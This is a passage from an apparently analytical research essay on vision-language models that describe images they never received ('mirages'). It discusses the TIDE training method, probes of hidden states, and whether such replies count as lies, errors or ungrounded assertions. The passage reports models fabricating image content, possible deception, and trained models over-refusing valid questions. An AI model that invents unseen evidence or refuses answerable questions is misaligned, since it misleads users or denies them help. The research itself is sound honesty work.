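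The training data also contains no missing or unrelated images, so the loss never depends on how the model responds to them. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that in these cases the model answers as if it had received a typical image for the question. This would explain why invented medical images so often show disease, but it is an assumption about how models generalize. They show mathematically that standard training does not penalize the model for inventing an image, but not that it rewards the model for doing so.

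Their method, TIDE, has two stages. In the first, the projector learns to match each question with its correct image rather than with wrong ones, while the encoder and language model stay frozen. In the second, small added weights in the language model train on four versions of every question:

- with the correct image, the target is the answer;
- with a blank image, the target is to say that the image is blank;
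- with a wrong image of the same type, such as another chest X-ray, the target is to say that the image doesn't show what the question asks about;
- with a wrong image of a different type, the target is the same.

Training used 3,000 questions, and the final test used 1,000 others. Across 15 training runs on ten base models, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Another language model judged the replies. A check against human labels suggests that the judge counted too many mirages, so the true rates are probably lower.

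Training reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate, averaged over four runs, from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images of a different type. On wrong images of the same type, the rate fell only from 37.5% to 24.4%. A different chest X-ray resembles the right one, so the model has to notice details to tell them apart. On MMStar, a benchmark that wasn't part of the training, the overall mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy.

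The drawback is that the model declines questions it could have answered. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 14.8% of questions with the correct image, up from 2.6%, and individual runs ranged from 3.5 to 25.0%. One run with InternVL3-8B reached the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but declined 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9 to 35.9%.

The second stage explains these results better than the theory does. Ahmed and colleagues prove that one contrast between images rules out a model that ignores the images, but the first stage uses a different contrast. When they trained with the contrast from the proof, mirages stayed near their original level.

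### An absence signal or a habit of refusing

Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples to find out what produced the effect. The table shows mirage rates for each kind of image, and the last column shows how often the model wrongly declined to answer when given the correct image.

| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same type | Wrong, different type | Wrongly declined |
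|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Correct and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Correct and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four versions | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Refusals of unanswerable text questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

A general habit of refusing can't explain these results. Training on refusals of text questions about valid images hardly helped, so the model has to learn to decline because of the image. But training on blank images eliminated mirages only for blank images. If this training had taught the model to report a general internal signal for missing evidence, it should have reduced mirages for wrong images too. The model may have learned only to refuse when the picture is black.

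Training on wrong images also reduced mirages on blank ones, so it transferred better. The model trained on all four versions declined more often as the researchers blurred a valid photo, which suggests some sensitivity to the amount of evidence. Still, the training could have taught the model a new way to compare question and image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a separate image-text network that rejected questions that didn't fit the image reduced mirages about as much, without access to the VLM's internal states.

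A probe on the original model's hidden states also detected most mirages, but it rejected more valid questions. So some of the relevant information was already present before the training. Removing the probe's direction from the trained model's hidden states would show whether the refusals depend on it. If the model still refuses, the training probably created another mechanism for refusing.

These results don't show that the model reports on its own states, since "The image is blank" is a statement about the image. They also don't show that TIDE helps a model notice that a kettle is missing from a valid photo. On HallusionBench, which includes questions about misleading images, the trained models did no better than the original. Conversely, training on false claims about valid images still left the mirage rate at 73.9%. Both findings fit the earlier evidence that detecting a missing image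 and detecting a missing object are largely separate abilities. The failure of preference training on black pictures doesn't contradict TIDE's success, because many of the rejected examples in that training were refusals.

A model can also be right to refuse a question but give the wrong reason. He and Chen tested a method that inserts "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because" whenever a probe flags a question. The method chose correctly between answering and declining 81.3% of the time, but only 26.0% of its replies had correct content. The probe detected that something was missing, but the model made up what it was.

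### Lying, error and assertion without grounds

Ahmed and colleagues describe honesty "in its narrowest sense" as reporting only what was observed. A model can fail at this in different ways. On the usual definition, a person lies by asserting something they believe is false, normally to deceive. Someone who asserts a false statement they sincerely believe makes an error. Someone who describes a restaurant they have never visited asserts something without adequate grounds, even if the description turns out to be true.

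A false "yes" is a lie only if the model has an internal state that represents the kettle's absence and meets a reasonable standard for belief, and something else, such as a reward for agreeing with the user, leads it to say "yes" anyway. Finding that state would be only part of the evidence. The state should also guide the model when it has no reason to mislead, such as when deciding whether to look for a kettle elsewhere, and the model should answer correctly once the reason to mislead is removed.

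The warning in *MM-AQA* looks a little like this, since the models declined to answer more often when they faced possible consequences. But a warning can also make a model require more evidence before it answers, without any deception. OpenAI labeled replies about missing charts as deceptive, but it scored only the replies, so those results don't show that a model lied either.

A false "yes" about a kettle is an error, in the sense of a mistaken belief, only if the model has internal states that support the kettle's presence. This description fits cases where the encoder represents a toaster as a kettle, and perhaps the pizzas in Gemma's zebra photo. It fits less well when LLaVA-1.5-7B has little evidence for a lamp and answers "yes" because its threshold is very low. That answer is wrong, but calling it a mistaken belief credits the model with a more definite view than the evidence supports.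 Most false yeses probably fall between an error and an assertion on weak grounds, and the proportion will differ between models.

A mirage is best classified as an ungrounded assertion. The model describes an image it didn't receive, so the description has no visual grounds, whatever the model's hidden states contain. A correct guess about a missing chart is still a mirage, even though it isn't an error. We can classify an answer this way without a theory of belief, by checking whether it depended on suitable evidence.

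That check must allow for evidence that arrives indirectly. *Look Before You Commit* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which can fill in a reply's words out of order. Nearly 90% of their high-confidence word choices were insensitive to whether the model could access the image at that moment. Some of those words may have had no basis in the image, while others may have drawn on it through earlier words, as in captions.

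### Whether the model knows

Ferdous, He and Chen, and Madhusudhan and colleagues all see a gap between what VLMs represent internally and what they report. The best evidence is that Qwen2.5-VL-3B's internal states encode whether a question is answerable even when the model is answering normally. Gemma left some concepts unreported, but changing how it reported recovered the right concept, which shows that such a gap is possible.

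Skeptics reply that a successful probe shows only what researchers can work out from the model's states, as Liao and colleagues' results on spatial relations suggest. The weak results that He and Chen got on other benchmarks are another reason to doubt that their signal shows the model knows evidence is missing, since a person who knew this would also notice missing evidence in unfamiliar kinds of questions.

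The skeptics are right that decoding alone doesn't justify the word "know". Their argument is weaker when the signal also affects what the model does. He and Chen's direction could be tested for this by removing it while the model answers normally. If the model stopped making the few correct refusals it now makes, or hedged less about what it couldn't see, that would mean it was already using the signal. If only its explicit judgements of answerability got worse, that would mean the model can use the signal when asked but uses it little in its ordinary answers.
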